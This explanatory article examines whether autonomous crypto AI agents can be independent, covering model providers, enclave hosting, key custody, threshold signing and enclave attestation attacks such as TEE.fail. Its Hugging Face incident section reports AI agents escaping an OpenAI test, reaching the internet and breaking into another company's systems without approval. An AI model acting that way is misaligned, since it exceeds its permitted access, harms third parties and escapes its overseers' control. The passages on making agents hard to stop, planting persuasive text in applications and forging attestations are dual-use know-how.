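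By May interest had faded somewhat. SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research* listed 4,524 stars (a kind of bookmark) for the project, but the latest change to the code was a month old, and SourcePulse rated the maintainers' responsiveness "Inactive". It's unclear whether the project was still active in late 2026. A copy of the code can keep running on someone's computer for years without maintenance, but it needs Conway's servers to respond unless that person has rewritten it.

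### Buterin's two objections

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied to Wen's announcement on 19 February with "Bro, this is wrong." He had two main complaints, which are easy to confuse because both concern who has control.

One objection to Automaton was that it wasn't sovereign, since it relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Buterin accused Wen of encouraging the idea that "centralized trust assumptions can be put in a corner and ignored", according to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*. Ethereum exists largely to remove such assumptions. The objection is correct about Automaton as Wen published it, and if anything too mild, because it leaves out Conway.

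Buterin's other complaint was that a truly independent agent would lengthen the "feedback distance between humans and AIs", a phrase from his post, which ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reproduces. If people see an agent's results late, or can't act on them, they correct its mistakes late or never. He thought that this distance produced worthless content for now, and that if AI became powerful enough to be dangerous, it would raise the risk of an irreversible outcome that went against humanity. Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) compares the delay to checking a new driver's record at the end of the month and finding that the car left the road long ago.

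A builder can't fully satisfy both of Buterin's objections by changing the model. An automaton running an open-weight model on its own hardware would no longer depend on OpenAI or Anthropic, but those companies could no longer notice misuse and cut it off. Buterin's objections are consistent, because he wants AI that strengthens people, not a better-built automaton. But someone who accepts only his objection to depending on those companies will probably try to build one.

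Wen doesn't seem to have answered Buterin directly. In his interview that day, he argued that building such agents in the open, where a community can watch them, is safer than letting them develop in secret. This partly addresses the worry about feedback, although people who can watch thousands of agents may not be able to correct them. It doesn't address the point about centralized trust. He came closest to that in his original essay, where he wrote that the best open models were only months behind the leading ones. If so, an automaton could leave the big providers without losing much capability.

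### What open weights remove

Once a company has published a model's parameters, it can stop offering the file, but everyone who downloaded it still has a working copy. Those copies have no retirement date, nobody can remotely replace them with another version, and an order like the one in June couldn't switch them off. The provider therefore can't stop an agent that keeps its own copy from using the model.

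The hardware a model needs depends on its size. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote in November about running Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. Its 27 billion parameters would fill 54 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, but people often compress parameters to about half a byte each with a small loss of quality, reducing this model to about 13.5 gigabytes. Even with a few more gigabytes for the text it is processing, it fits on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory.

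If the laptop draws 100 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it day and night costs about 130 dollars a year. A grant agent running for ten minutes every Monday would use less than a cent's worth of electricity per run. As recently as February, Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* called running models at home unrealistic for most hobbyists.

Bigger open models cost more to run. Kimi K2.5, the one open-weight model on Conway's list, has about a trillion parameters and needs about 500 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte per parameter. That takes about eight data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. At an assumed 2.50 dollars per chip per hour, they cost 20 dollars an hour, or about 175,000 dollars a year running continuously. The grant agent could manage with an hour a week, for about 1,040 dollars a year.

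The agent could also pay a company to run an open model, which is cheaper still. Telnyx sells access to 22 open models for between a fifth of a cent and about 15 cents per call. Customers need only a crypto wallet, with no account or API key. At the highest price, one call a week comes to about eight dollars a year. Telnyx can still refuse a customer, drop a model or run a more heavily compressed version than the customer expects. But another company can offer exactly the same model, whereas only Anthropic can authorise another supplier for Claude.

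In late 2026, the best open-weight models still trail the best hosted ones by some months, as Wen estimated. A model that fits on a laptop is further behind. Whether the gap matters depends on the agent's work. Last year's model can probably tell well-maintained software from abandoned software, but an agent that trades against other agents may steadily lose money if the others use better models.

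Keeping the same model for years has drawbacks of its own. Its knowledge stops at the end of training, so after five years the grant agent would be judging software that didn't exist when the model was trained. Applicants could also download the same model and test hundreds of drafts against it until one reliably won. If they found a phrase that always worked, no provider would fix the weakness, and the phrase would keep working until somebody replaced the model.

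The operator runs the agent's computer and keeps it powered. Even when the model's weights are open, the operator can switch the agent off, or replace the model file with a different one and let the same key sign the new model's transactions.

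## The machine: hosting the agent and its memory

Besides the model, an agent's computer has to run the loop that calls it, and the agent's memory has to be stored somewhere too.

### What has to keep running

The loop is the easiest part to replace. For the grant agent, it might be a few hundred lines of code, and any donor who has a copy can start it again.

Memory is harder because a language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so anything the agent needs to remember must be stored in a file or database that the loop feeds back to the model. The chain records that the agent paid the ninth applicant 400 dollars, but not why, or that it turned another maintainer down until she fixed a security hole. If the agent restarts without its stored memory, it has the same model, key and money but may pay different people.

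Most agents also depend on outside services. Sovra, an AI cartoonist that Eigen Labs launched in February 2026, depends on many. It looks for news on Twitter, draws cartoons about it and posts them. It also auctions off a custom cartoon every six hours, according to *Sovra*, the launch post from EigenCloud, Eigen Labs' computing platform. The project's README, also titled *Sovra*, lists Anthropic's Claude for reasoning, Google's Gemini for pictures, other firms for video and voice, Cloudflare for storing images and Vercel for the website. If the voice service closed, Sovra could carry on without narration. The README marks the Anthropic key and the Twitter credentials as required, so losing either would stop the work.

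### What an enclave protects

The simplest way to host an agent is on a single rented server. The hosting company can then read the agent's memory, change its program or switch it off, and so can anyone who gets into the developer's account. An enclave protects against reading the memory and changing the program, but not against switching the agent off.

In computer security, confidentiality means that outsiders can't read the data, integrity means that nobody has tampered with the program or its results, and availability means that the system can be used when someone needs it. Allen and colleagues point out that different kinds of trusted computer achieve different subsets of these properties, and they credit enclaves with confidentiality and integrity, and blockchains with integrity and availability.

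| Where the agent runs | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rented server | The host can read everything | The host can change the program | The host can stop it |
| An enclave on one server | The host normally can't read the memory | Attestation identifies the program | The host can stop it |
| Several independent hosts, no enclaves | Each host can read its copy | Each host can change its copy | Another host can take over, if a copy and its memory are ready |
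| A blockchain | Data is public by default | Every node checks the result | No single node can stop it |

The enclave is weak in the last column because the host still supplies its electricity, processor time, disk and network connection. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory, but encryption cannot force the host to keep supplying these resources. An attestation can prove which program an enclave is running now, but not that the machine will stay on.

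A host can also interfere without cutting the power, for example by dropping or delaying the agent's messages. The encryption helps a little, because a host that sees only scrambled traffic can't easily block a payment to the ninth applicant while letting one to the fourth through. But the host can still block everything the agent sends to a particular node provider, or all of the agent's messages.

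Eigen Labs' documentation for EigenCompute, the enclave service that Sovra uses, is fairly open about the lack of any guarantee that a program will keep running. The table of threats in EigenCloud's *Security and Trust Model* covers theft, leaks and tampering, but not a host that switches the machine off. EigenCloud's *Trust Guarantees* lists "liveness guarantees" as planned rather than current. An earlier version of the documentation, EigenCloud's *EigenCompute Overview*, made no commitments about uptime. proof0s' *Live on EigenCompute TEE*, the page of a small project built on the service, lists denial of service as a known limitation.

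### Moving the memory

Even a well-meaning host sometimes has to restart its machines. Nakatsuka, Ozturk and colleagues (2022) give the example of a cloud company that must install firmware updates to protect enclaves against newly discovered attacks. If the host can't first move an enclave's contents to another machine, the restart may destroy them, including any agent memory stored there.

The usual protection is an encrypted backup. The agent has to encrypt the data itself before saving it, because enclave hardware doesn't necessarily protect the disk. AMD's version encrypts memory but leaves stored files readable to the host, as Internet Computer's *Trusted Execution Environments* explains. The backup must also be decryptable only inside a verified and authorised enclave, a condition that *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration* (2025) sets for any saved enclave state. Otherwise the host could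 copy the backup and read it.

This makes an enclave agent harder to revive than an ordinary one, for which a copy of the files is enough. However many people have copies of the enclave agent's backup, none of them can open it unless whoever controls the decryption key approves the new machine.

Encryption can reveal that somebody has altered a backup, but a genuine copy from three months ago still opens correctly. If the database's owner supplied that copy, the grant agent would restart without its memory of the decisions it had made since. It could detect this by comparing its notes with the payments on the chain. If it had also stored a fingerprint of each new backup there, it could check the copy against the latest one.

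### Who can bring Sovra back

Sovra's launch post calls its backup system "resurrection" and promises the "same identity, same memory, new machine". The documentation shows roughly what that takes:

1. Somebody starts the program. EigenCloud's *Operate application* lists commands for starting, stopping and terminating an app. Anything held only in working memory is lost when the app stops.
2. A coordinator run by Eigen Labs places the program in an Intel enclave on a Google Cloud machine, as described in EigenCloud's *Architecture*.
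3. A key service checks the enclave's attestation, and checks that the code matches a version approved on the blockchain.
4. The service releases a secret phrase from which the program recreates its wallet. It computes the phrase from the app's ID, so the new machine gets the old wallet.
5. The program fetches its encrypted backup from a database and the loop starts again.

Eigen Labs controls the second, third and fourth steps. According to EigenCloud's *EigenCompute KMS*, Eigen Labs runs the key service for all apps on a single node, which is also in Google Cloud. A failure at Google could therefore take down both Sovra's machine and the service that has to approve a new one. A restart would also fail without the attestation check, and EigenCloud has named both Google and Intel as the party that performs it.

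Eigen Labs planned to split the key service among several operators in early 2026. At least two-thirds of them would have to cooperate. With nine operators, the service would survive the loss of any three, but four could block every restart by refusing to cooperate. The documentation describes this version as planned, although EigenCloud's *Verifiable Agent Trust using Intel and Google Cloud* already advertises distributed key management.

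The backup goes to a Postgres database, which the README treats as optional. The database's host can't read the backup but can delete it. If that happened, a restarted Sovra would keep its old name and wallet but lose its accumulated opinions, which the README calls its worldview.

Sovra therefore needs one particular operator, though not one particular server. That makes it hard to agree with EigenCloud's *Building for the Agentic Era*, where Eigen Labs writes that Sovra's identity and saved state are "not dependent on a single operator or server". The launch post defines "unstoppability" more narrowly, as running without a human who holds the keys, approves every step or runs "the only server". An agent could meet that definition even if one company can stop it with a command.

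The terminate command deletes the app and makes the wallet's secret phrase permanently inaccessible, and the documentation warns developers to withdraw the money first. Eigen Labs listed "renouncing ownership" and delays before upgrades among its plans for Sovra. These would weaken the developer's control but would not oblige Google to keep a machine running.

Someone also has to pay for the machine. An early version of EigenCloud's *Billing* priced the type that the README specifies at 519 dollars a month, and said the company would start turning off some apps in January 2026. At four auctions a day, or about 120 a month, an average winning bid of 4.33 dollars would have covered the machine, but not Claude or the other services. The launch post listed paying for its own computing among Sovra's future steps. Eigen Labs later wrote, in EigenCloud's *From wallet to company*, that Sovra "sustains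 itself financially", but gave no accounts. According to EigenCloud's current billing page, customers can pay by card or with credits bought in a dollar-pegged token, so an agent can pay without a bank.

### When a cloud region fails

A backup is only useful if there's a machine to restart on. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, disrupted its data centres in northern Virginia for just over 14 hours. According to Amazon, two automated programs that maintained the internet address of a central database service interfered with each other and left the address blank. Other Amazon services needed that database, so the disruption spread to them.

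Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, told customers that many of them couldn't access the exchange but that their funds were safe. Ethereum kept adding blocks throughout, and its contracts worked for anyone who could reach them.

For much of the outage, Amazon's customers in the region had trouble starting new servers, while most existing servers kept running. An agent already running there might have been fine, but if its machine had just failed and its recovery plan was to start another in the same region, it would have had to wait. If it also had a loan to repay before the lender sold its collateral, it could have lost a good deal of money.

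An agent's machine can also keep running while its connections fail. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, had severe failures for about three hours and needed nearly six to recover fully. Cloudflare traced the failures to a change in database permissions that doubled the size of a file used to detect bots, which crashed the software reading it. The affected services included X, ChatGPT and many crypto websites. Sovra didn't exist yet, but an agent like it would have been unable to post.

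### Markets of independent hosts

An agent can avoid depending on one cloud company by renting machines from many unrelated owners. On Akash, a customer posts a job, hosts bid for it, and the winner is paid from a deposit on a blockchain for as long as the job runs. io.net combines machines from different owners into clusters for AI work. Hu and Rong write that such networks reward hosts for verifiable uptime. They also write that Phala runs programs in enclaves on independently owned machines.

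Using several hosts can greatly reduce downtime. If each of three hosts is down one percent of the time and their failures are unrelated, all three are down together for a millionth of the time, or about half a minute a year. But if every job has to go through one coordinator that is down a tenth of a percent of the time, the coordinator alone causes almost nine hours of downtime a year, however many hosts there are.

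Keeping a spare copy running so that it can take over at once creates the risk that both copies will act. Eigen Labs lists "replica prevention" among the features it is still developing. The grant treasury is safe from this risk because the contract rejects a second payment in the same week, but two copies of a trading agent might each make a purchase that only one should have made.

The agent's memory also needs to be stored separately from the host. On Akash, even "persistent" storage lasts only as long as the agreement with that host. If the host drops out, a new one can run the same program but won't have the old files. Without enclaves, each additional host can also read the agent's secrets.

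A market's size doesn't show how many of its hosts could take over running an agent. Akash had several dozen active hosts in 2025, but an agent that needs an enclave, a particular kind of chip and a low price may find that only a few qualify, and some of those may share an owner or a data centre. Many of Akash's standard job descriptions also restrict jobs to hosts approved by an auditor linked to Akash's founding company. A customer can remove that condition, but will then know less about the host.

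The coordinator's power varies by network. Akash matches jobs with hosts through public bids on a blockchain, so its founding company can't easily keep a customer out, though any host can decline to bid or end an agreement. io.net assigns work through the company's own software, and the company can refuse a customer or remove a host. *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*, by an engineer at Chutes, another such network, describes managing workloads and upgrades across hundreds of independently owned clusters without exposing users' data. This protects secrecy well, but one faulty upgrade could reach hundreds of owners' machines. Allen and colleagues remark that many crypto projects are "decentralized in name only", and a reasonable first test of whether hosting is decentralized is who bills the customer.

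The same goes for the Spore.fun agents that their developers reportedly can't terminate. The owners of the machines can still turn them off, and Phala, whose cloud the agents use, may be able to stop all the agents.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

A model's location mattered a great deal in July 2026, when AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. The agents had reached the internet by 8 July and got into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

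Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that these agents were "rogue" but not "sovereign". They acted without any human's approval on networks they had no right to be on. But their weights (the model's parameters) stayed on OpenAI's computers, which somebody could have unplugged as a last resort. Ball also noted that the agents didn't copy their weights or try to obtain other computers to run on.

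OpenAI's account of its response fits this description. The company began stopping the tests on 19 July, after a security alert. According to its technical report, by 23 July it had locked down the model's weights and reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down. On 25 July, the report adds, it ended all training and inference with the model responsible. The agents had also run code on another company's platform, but anything they left there would have lost the model directing it.

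Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but had no way to stop them from running. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that it had detected and responded to the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that the company knew at that point that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model was behind it. OpenAI could stop the agents at any time, but didn't connect them with the break-in until 20 July. An earlier alert, on 27 June, had led its staff to related activity in the same series of tests, and they had advised that there was no need to stop the run.

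Ball expects that truly sovereign agents will eventually spread across dozens of cloud companies and become extremely difficult to dismantle. Finding every copy takes time even inside one company. On 29 July, OpenAI found one more version still running, six days after it had reported that the whole model family was shut down.

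## The signature: who can move the agent's money

An agent whose model and machine are working still can't spend the money in its treasury unless it satisfies the contract's check. The grant treasury pays only on orders signed with one private key, and that rule applies to the agent as much as to a thief. An agent that has lost its key can still see the balance, as anyone can, but can't spend it.

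A builder can protect most parts of an agent by keeping spares. Doing this with a key is riskier, because each copy guards against loss but can also be stolen.

### A key in a file

In the simplest arrangement, the agent's program reads the key from a file on its server. Anyone else who can read the file, such as the hosting company, the developer or an intruder, can also spend the money. If the program gives the model access to the key, a stranger may be able to prompt the agent to reveal it.

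The host or the developer can also block payments by deleting the file. If it was the only copy, nobody can ever move the money again. Keeping copies in three places makes that unlikely, but a thief needs only one of them. A stolen key still works for its owner, so the theft may go unnoticed until the thief moves money.

The grant treasury's own rules limit the damage, but an agent whose key controls an ordinary wallet can lose everything in one transaction.

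### Wallet services

Many builders leave the key with a signing service instead. The survey *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes the usual design. The service keeps the key in an enclave, the agent's program requests signatures through an API, and the service checks each request against a policy before signing. An intruder on the agent's server can request payments but can't steal the key.

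Coinbase launched a service of this kind for AI agents in February 2026. The owner can cap how much the agent spends per session and per transaction. Reppel and Nickerson (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, call the wallets non-custodial and promise "true self-custody", although the keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure. The label makes some sense as a claim about theft, since Coinbase promises in *Server Wallets*, which covers a related product, that not even Coinbase can access the keys.

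But a company that can't read a key can still refuse to sign with it. According to Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI*, the company screens every transfer against US sanctions lists and blocks prohibited ones before they reach the chain. An agent that signs through Coinbase therefore loses much of the protection a blockchain offers against pressure to block payments.

The agent also has to log in. Coinbase's agent wallet and a similar product from Circle, the token issuer, both use a one-time code sent by email. Circle's sessions last seven days, and by default only the human owner receives the code. A grant agent that runs every Monday would need a new code almost every week, so if its owner died, it would probably miss the next grant or the one after. The owner can give the agent access to the inbox, but then the email provider can stop the agent too, and anyone who breaks into the inbox can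 log in as the agent.

Under its August 2026 terms, the signing company Turnkey (2026) holds customers responsible for everything their AI agents do. Customers must monitor their agents and revoke an agent's access if it does something it shouldn't. Turnkey treats its machine-readable policy rules as the real control and an agent's written instructions as advisory. A root credential gives full control of the account and bypasses every rule, so an agent that holds one can ignore its spending limits. Any other agent works under someone who holds one. The terms also require a person of legal age or an organisation behind each account, so they don't allow an agent without an owner to be a customer.

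Turnkey reserves the right to suspend or discontinue any part of its service at any time without notice. Coinbase (2024) claimed much the same right in its developer terms. Unpaid bills are a more ordinary danger. Turnkey may suspend a customer whose payment is 60 days late, while Privy, another wallet company, may do so after just over five days under its *Enterprise terms of service* (2025). An expired bank card could block one of the grant agent's payments within a fortnight.

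A customer can guard against a closure by exporting the key, which Turnkey and Coinbase's Server Wallets both allow. This would have saved the grant treasury from the problem Defender's customers faced, because the exported key still controls the same account. But somebody has to export it while the service is still responding, and afterwards the key is in a file again and the company's spending rules no longer apply.

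Some customers use a signing company through another firm. Alchemy's *End User Terms of Service* covers wallets that Alchemy offers through Turnkey, and if the two companies stop working together, users must export their keys to keep access. Losing the login can be worse. A Turnkey customer who has no backup and loses the only device that opens the account also loses the keys, which Turnkey can't restore.

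### A key that no person has seen

An agent that runs in its own enclave can keep its key there and sign transactions without a company's approval. The enclave has to generate the key itself, because a developer who makes the key elsewhere and loads it can't prove that they deleted every other copy.

A thief has to defeat the hardware or change the program to steal such a key. Researchers have defeated the hardware. *Crossroads* (2026), a design for handling assets across several blockchains, cites attacks that extracted secrets from commercial enclaves or forged attestations. It uses enclaves only as an extra layer, so its own security doesn't depend on them.

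Changing the program may be easier, because somebody usually has permission to do it. One developer told Hu and colleagues, "I need ultimate control over everything running inside the agent." That developer's company lets customers choose who governs updates: the holder of a single key, a group of signers, or an organisation that votes on the blockchain. Whoever can approve an update can approve one that sends the money somewhere else. Donors should find out who can approve updates before they rely on a sealed key.

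The host can still block payments by switching the enclave off, and a key with no backup or key service is lost if the machine is destroyed. Oasis' *Decentralized Key Management* describes a product meant to prevent this, in which the enclaves of several independent nodes manage the key together. Oasis, which sells the product, promises "no single point of failure". That's plausible if a server breaks, but if all the nodes use the same make of enclave, one hardware flaw might expose the key on all of them.

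### TEE_HEE

On 29 October 2024, Nous Research and Teleport, a project of the blockchain research company Flashbots, began the best-known public trial of a sealed key. They launched an AI agent called TEE_HEE and gave an enclave control of its accounts. The agent posted on X every 30 minutes and could send and receive ether.

The Ethereum key was the easy part. The enclave generated it, and the program never passed it to any outside service. The social media account was harder, because people can recover a lost password by email or phone, and the developers had to close off every such route:

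1. They gave the enclave the login for an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery option. The program confirmed that this one had none and changed the password.
2. The program logged in to Twitter, set a new password there and linked the account to that email address. It removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all open sessions.
3. It obtained a token for posting through Twitter's official interface, which was less likely to look suspicious than a program operating a browser.
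4. The enclave produced an attestation that included the account's username. The published code did this only after the takeover, so the attestation was evidence that the takeover had happened.

This was good evidence that the developers had no working password and couldn't write or delete posts themselves, but weaker evidence that no human could influence the posts. The program sent its questions to OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to various models, and the developers acknowledged that they trusted it to do so faithfully. An employee there could in principle have written TEE_HEE's posts without changing the attestation.

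Outsiders couldn't check every setting either. The file that told the enclave which program to run also contained API keys, so the developers couldn't publish it. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* explains how they instead proved cryptographically that the file named the published program, while keeping the rest of the file secret.

About half an hour after the announcement, somebody launched a token called $TEE, which soon had a nominal value of 45 million dollars. Phala wrote that neither the agent nor its creators had made it, and that the attestation data made this easy to verify. The attestation could support the claim about the agent, but it couldn't show whether the creators had launched the token from their own wallets.

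The developers also built in a time lock. Seven days after launch, the program would print the account's credentials to a log so that the administrator could take the account back or pass it to another AI. The goal stated in the project's README was a "technically irreversible" transfer of control, but this one was designed to last a week. The limit was probably wise, since the developers couldn't delete an abusive post.

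If the machine had failed on the third day, the passwords would have been lost with it, and the email account had no recovery option. After the seventh day, the account was recoverable, but the time lock covered only the account's credentials. Ether in the agent's wallet would still have been lost with the machine unless the enclave's key was backed up some other way.

Several outsiders could have ended the experiment at any time. The developers noted that they could "pull the power plug" on the single machine. OpenRouter could have refused the agent's requests, and X could have suspended its account. X did take down another agent that used an enclave, according to that agent's developers in the forum thread *Seers X AI agent*. They weren't sure which rule it had broken and wondered whether it had mentioned a fictional character.

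TEE_HEE's credentials were due for release on 5 November 2024. Nous Research and its partners were still changing the code two days later. There seems to be no public record of whether they then took the account back, gave it to another AI or let it lapse. Whatever happened, the proof of exclusive control had expired by then.

### Splitting the key

A builder who doesn't want to rely on one key holder can use threshold signing. Each of n parties holds a share of the key, and any t of them can produce a signature together without assembling the key in one place. The chain receives one ordinary signature, so threshold signing works even for the grant treasury, which recognises only one account.

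Any t of the n holders can sign, so t dishonest holders can steal. Signing fails once n − t + 1 holders refuse or lose their shares, because fewer than t are left. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three holders can steal and three can block, while under a 2-of-5 rule two can steal and blocking takes four. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so for a fixed n, making blocking harder makes theft easier.

Suppose that each holder has a 10 percent chance of joining a theft and a 10 percent chance of becoming unavailable, and that the holders' fates are unrelated:

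| Rule | Holders who can steal | Refusals that block | Chance of theft | Chance of blocked funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 1% | 19% |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

The 3-of-5 rule cuts both risks to less than a tenth of what they are with one key. Much of that benefit disappears if the holders aren't independent. For example, five shares on machines rented from one cloud company can all become unavailable at once.

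Some commercial products split keys to keep a person in charge. Under Botwallet's *Terms of Service* (2026), the agent holds one share and the company holds the other. Both must sign, so neither can take the money alone, but either can stop any payment. The customer can export both shares and use them freely. Cobo, another wallet company, keeps a share on the owner's phone, where the owner can also approve operations or cut off the agent's access.

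The right threshold depends on what a thief could do with a signature. An agent that trades its whole balance needs a high threshold. For the grant treasury, 2-of-5 is probably enough, because its cap and list of recipients leave two dishonest holders very little to steal.

They could still stop the grants. The treasury contract allows one payment a week and sets no minimum, so two hostile holders could send a maintainer one cent as soon as each week's interval ended. If they got their transaction in first every time, no real grant would go out. Blocking a payment by refusing to sign takes four holders, but two who can sign may be able to block grants by making useless payments.

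A group can replace its members by issuing fresh shares of the same key to a new set of holders. This is useful with an immutable treasury, which can't accept a different account. But the old shares don't expire, so former holders can still sign if enough of them kept their shares to meet the signing threshold.

The holders also need a way to decide what to sign. If they approve whatever the agent's server sends, an intruder on the server can still trigger payments. The opening post of *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a thread on the Ethereum research forum ethresear.ch, suggests that each holder run its own copy of the agent and that they sign only after the copies agree on an action. This multiplies the cost of inference. Signing may also stall if the model is a little unpredictable and five copies pick five different applicants.

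### Replacing the key with a proof

The opening post on ethresear.ch discusses other ways to protect an agent's key on a server that somebody might break into. One is to use an enclave, and another is to scramble the program so that nobody can find the key inside it, though current methods are far too slow to be practical. In a third design, the server sends each transaction with a SNARK, a short mathematical proof that the agreed program produced it. The owner's phone or laptop holds the key, checks the proof and signs the transaction.

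The first person to reply objected to the phone, calling it "another point of failure". They said the design didn't need it, because a smart contract could check the proof and make the payment without a private key. The original poster agreed that this would be an improvement.

The reply's main argument was redundancy. A key exists only in particular places, and the agent stops when the last copy is lost. A contract that checks results can accept one from any machine that runs the right program, so if the first host disappears, somebody else can start the program again without being given a secret. The grant treasury wouldn't need different code, because its builder could name a second contract as the decider and have that contract check the results.

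The same reply described a version in which an operator puts down a deposit, runs the agent and posts its decision. The contract waits before acting on the decision. If somebody proves it wrong, or most of the other operators reject it, the first operator loses the deposit. The delay would matter little for weekly grants but would be too long for fast trading. The scheme also needs enough honest operators to outvote the dishonest ones.

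Another participant argued that keeping a key secret is too much to require of an enclave. Somebody who can tamper with a program inside an enclave can also extract its secrets, but somebody who can read the secrets can't necessarily tamper with the program. A contract that relies on an attestation instead of a hidden key should therefore survive some attacks that would empty a wallet. The two kinds of attack that *Crossroads* cites fit this argument fairly well. If the contract doesn't use a secret, an attacker can't spend its money with leaked secrets, but could still pass its check with a forged attestation.

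*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes a wallet contract that either requires an attestation with each payment or keeps a list of approved enclave keys. The list is simpler, but it ties the money to particular machines. If the contract is immutable and every machine with a key on the list fails permanently, the funds are stuck, just as they would be if a single key controlled them and was lost.

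One participant on ethresear.ch recommended Amazon's existing key-management service, which signs on request and can restrict what an agent does, as simpler and cheaper than something new. That's reasonable advice for an owner who wants to keep control of the agent, but using the service also means that Amazon can stop the payments.

A contract that checks results has no key holder who can steal the money or refuse to sign, but it still needs somebody to run the model and send the result. The check can also become obsolete. If an immutable contract accepts results only from one exact program, and that program calls a hosted model that its provider later retires, nobody can produce a result the contract will accept.

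## Proving to a contract that a given model made the decision

A contract that accepts results from any machine doesn't depend on a particular host or key holder, but anyone can send it a forged result. Suppose the grant treasury's decider is a second contract that takes an answer from anyone who sends one. Any of the forty maintainers could skip the model, submit "pay me 500 dollars" each week and collect 26,000 dollars a year. The contract has to reject such answers without running the model itself.

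### What the contract checks

The contract needs assurance that an output came from running a stated program on a stated input, which Allen and colleagues call computational integrity. Solberg (2026) writes this as y = F(W, x, r) in *Sable*, which presents a system for proving such claims. The answer is y, F is the procedure for running the model, W is the model's parameters, x is the prompt, and r is a random seed used to pick among likely words.

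The contract can't store the model's parameters W, so it stores a commitment, a short fingerprint that in practice no other set of parameters will match. With an open-weight model, any donor can compute the fingerprint from the published file and compare. The contract also has to fix the prompt x. If the person running the model can choose the prompt, he can leave out every application but his own, and the model's answer will still be genuine. The applications therefore need a fingerprint on the chain before anyone runs the model, though whoever collects and posts them can still leave one out.

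Even a complete check proves only that the model produced the answer, not that the decision was good. The answer would still pass if the model misread an application, or if an applicant hid a sentence in the text that persuaded the model to choose them. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* makes the same point about businesses that buy AI services: accuracy, safety and suitability need separate evaluations.

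### Attestation from an enclave

The cheapest way to check a large model's answer uses an enclave:

1. The builder stores two things in the contract: the measurement of the accepted program and the chip maker's root certificate, a public key to which the maker's other signatures trace back.
2. A stranger starts the program in an enclave on his machine. The program loads the model file and checks its fingerprint, because the host could otherwise swap the file.
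3. The program reads the applications, compares them with the fingerprint on the chain and runs the model.
4. The hardware signs a statement that contains the program's measurement and the fingerprints of the input and the output.
5. The contract follows the signature back to the root certificate, checks the measurement and pays.

Running the model in an enclave slows it only a little. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. The enclave reduced throughput by 2.9 percent when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4 percent when it handled one. At the higher figure, a ten-minute run would take almost twelve minutes.

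The signed statement is equally short for large and small models, so the hardware limits model size. At one byte per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model just about fits in an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory.

An enclave can also attest to a call to a hosted model, but the contract must then rely on the provider's claim about which model responded.

The contract also relies on the chip maker. Song lists the maker's root keys, its firmware and the hardware's resistance to leaks among the things a verifier has to trust.

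### The 2025 attacks on enclave memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on enclaves: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three place a small device between a server's memory and its motherboard. According to SC Media, TEE.fail exploits Intel's and AMD's use of deterministic memory encryption. The same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text, so someone watching the traffic can recognise patterns and recover the secrets.

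Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with DDR4, an older kind of memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, so it can attack Intel's and AMD's latest enclaves, according to SecurityWeek. The device costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), and the researchers used it to take attestation keys from fully updated machines. With those keys, they could also get past Nvidia's check and run AI programs with no enclave protection.

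The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The attack takes three minutes, according to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Few people can get physical access to a server in a large cloud company's data centre. But the grant contract lets strangers run the model on their own machines, where they have both the access and the control from the start.

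Someone who has extracted an attestation key can sign a false statement that the accepted program chose him. If the contract accepts any genuine chip of a certain make, a key from one compromised machine anywhere in the world is enough to do this. The builder could accept only machines in named data centres, but then the companies that run those data centres could stop the agent.

The researchers forged attestations for BuilderNet, a working network whose members assemble Ethereum blocks inside enclaves, according to Particle.news' *Researchers Unveil TEE.Fail, a Low-Cost DDR5 Bus Attack That Breaks Intel, AMD* (2025). Such forgeries matter well beyond AI agents, since block builders use trusted computing for nearly half of Ethereum's blocks, by Allen and colleagues' estimate. The WireTap team had earlier shown the consequences of their attack for Phala and Secret, two networks that run confidential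 contracts in enclaves, and for the storage network Crust.

Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reported that they planned no mitigations. Both companies treat attacks that need physical access as outside the scope of these products' protection. That position is defensible for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's guards, but it doesn't help a contract whose design has to assume that the machine's owner is the attacker.

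### Who keeps the firmware list

An attestation also includes the machine's chip firmware version. The contract needs a rule for which versions to accept, and the versions it should accept keep changing. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists the flaws Downfall and CacheWarp in 2023, TDXdown and Heckler in 2024, and in February 2025 a weakness that let attackers load malicious low-level code onto AMD chips. Firmware updates fixed many such flaws, and each update changes what appears in an uncompromised machine's attestation.

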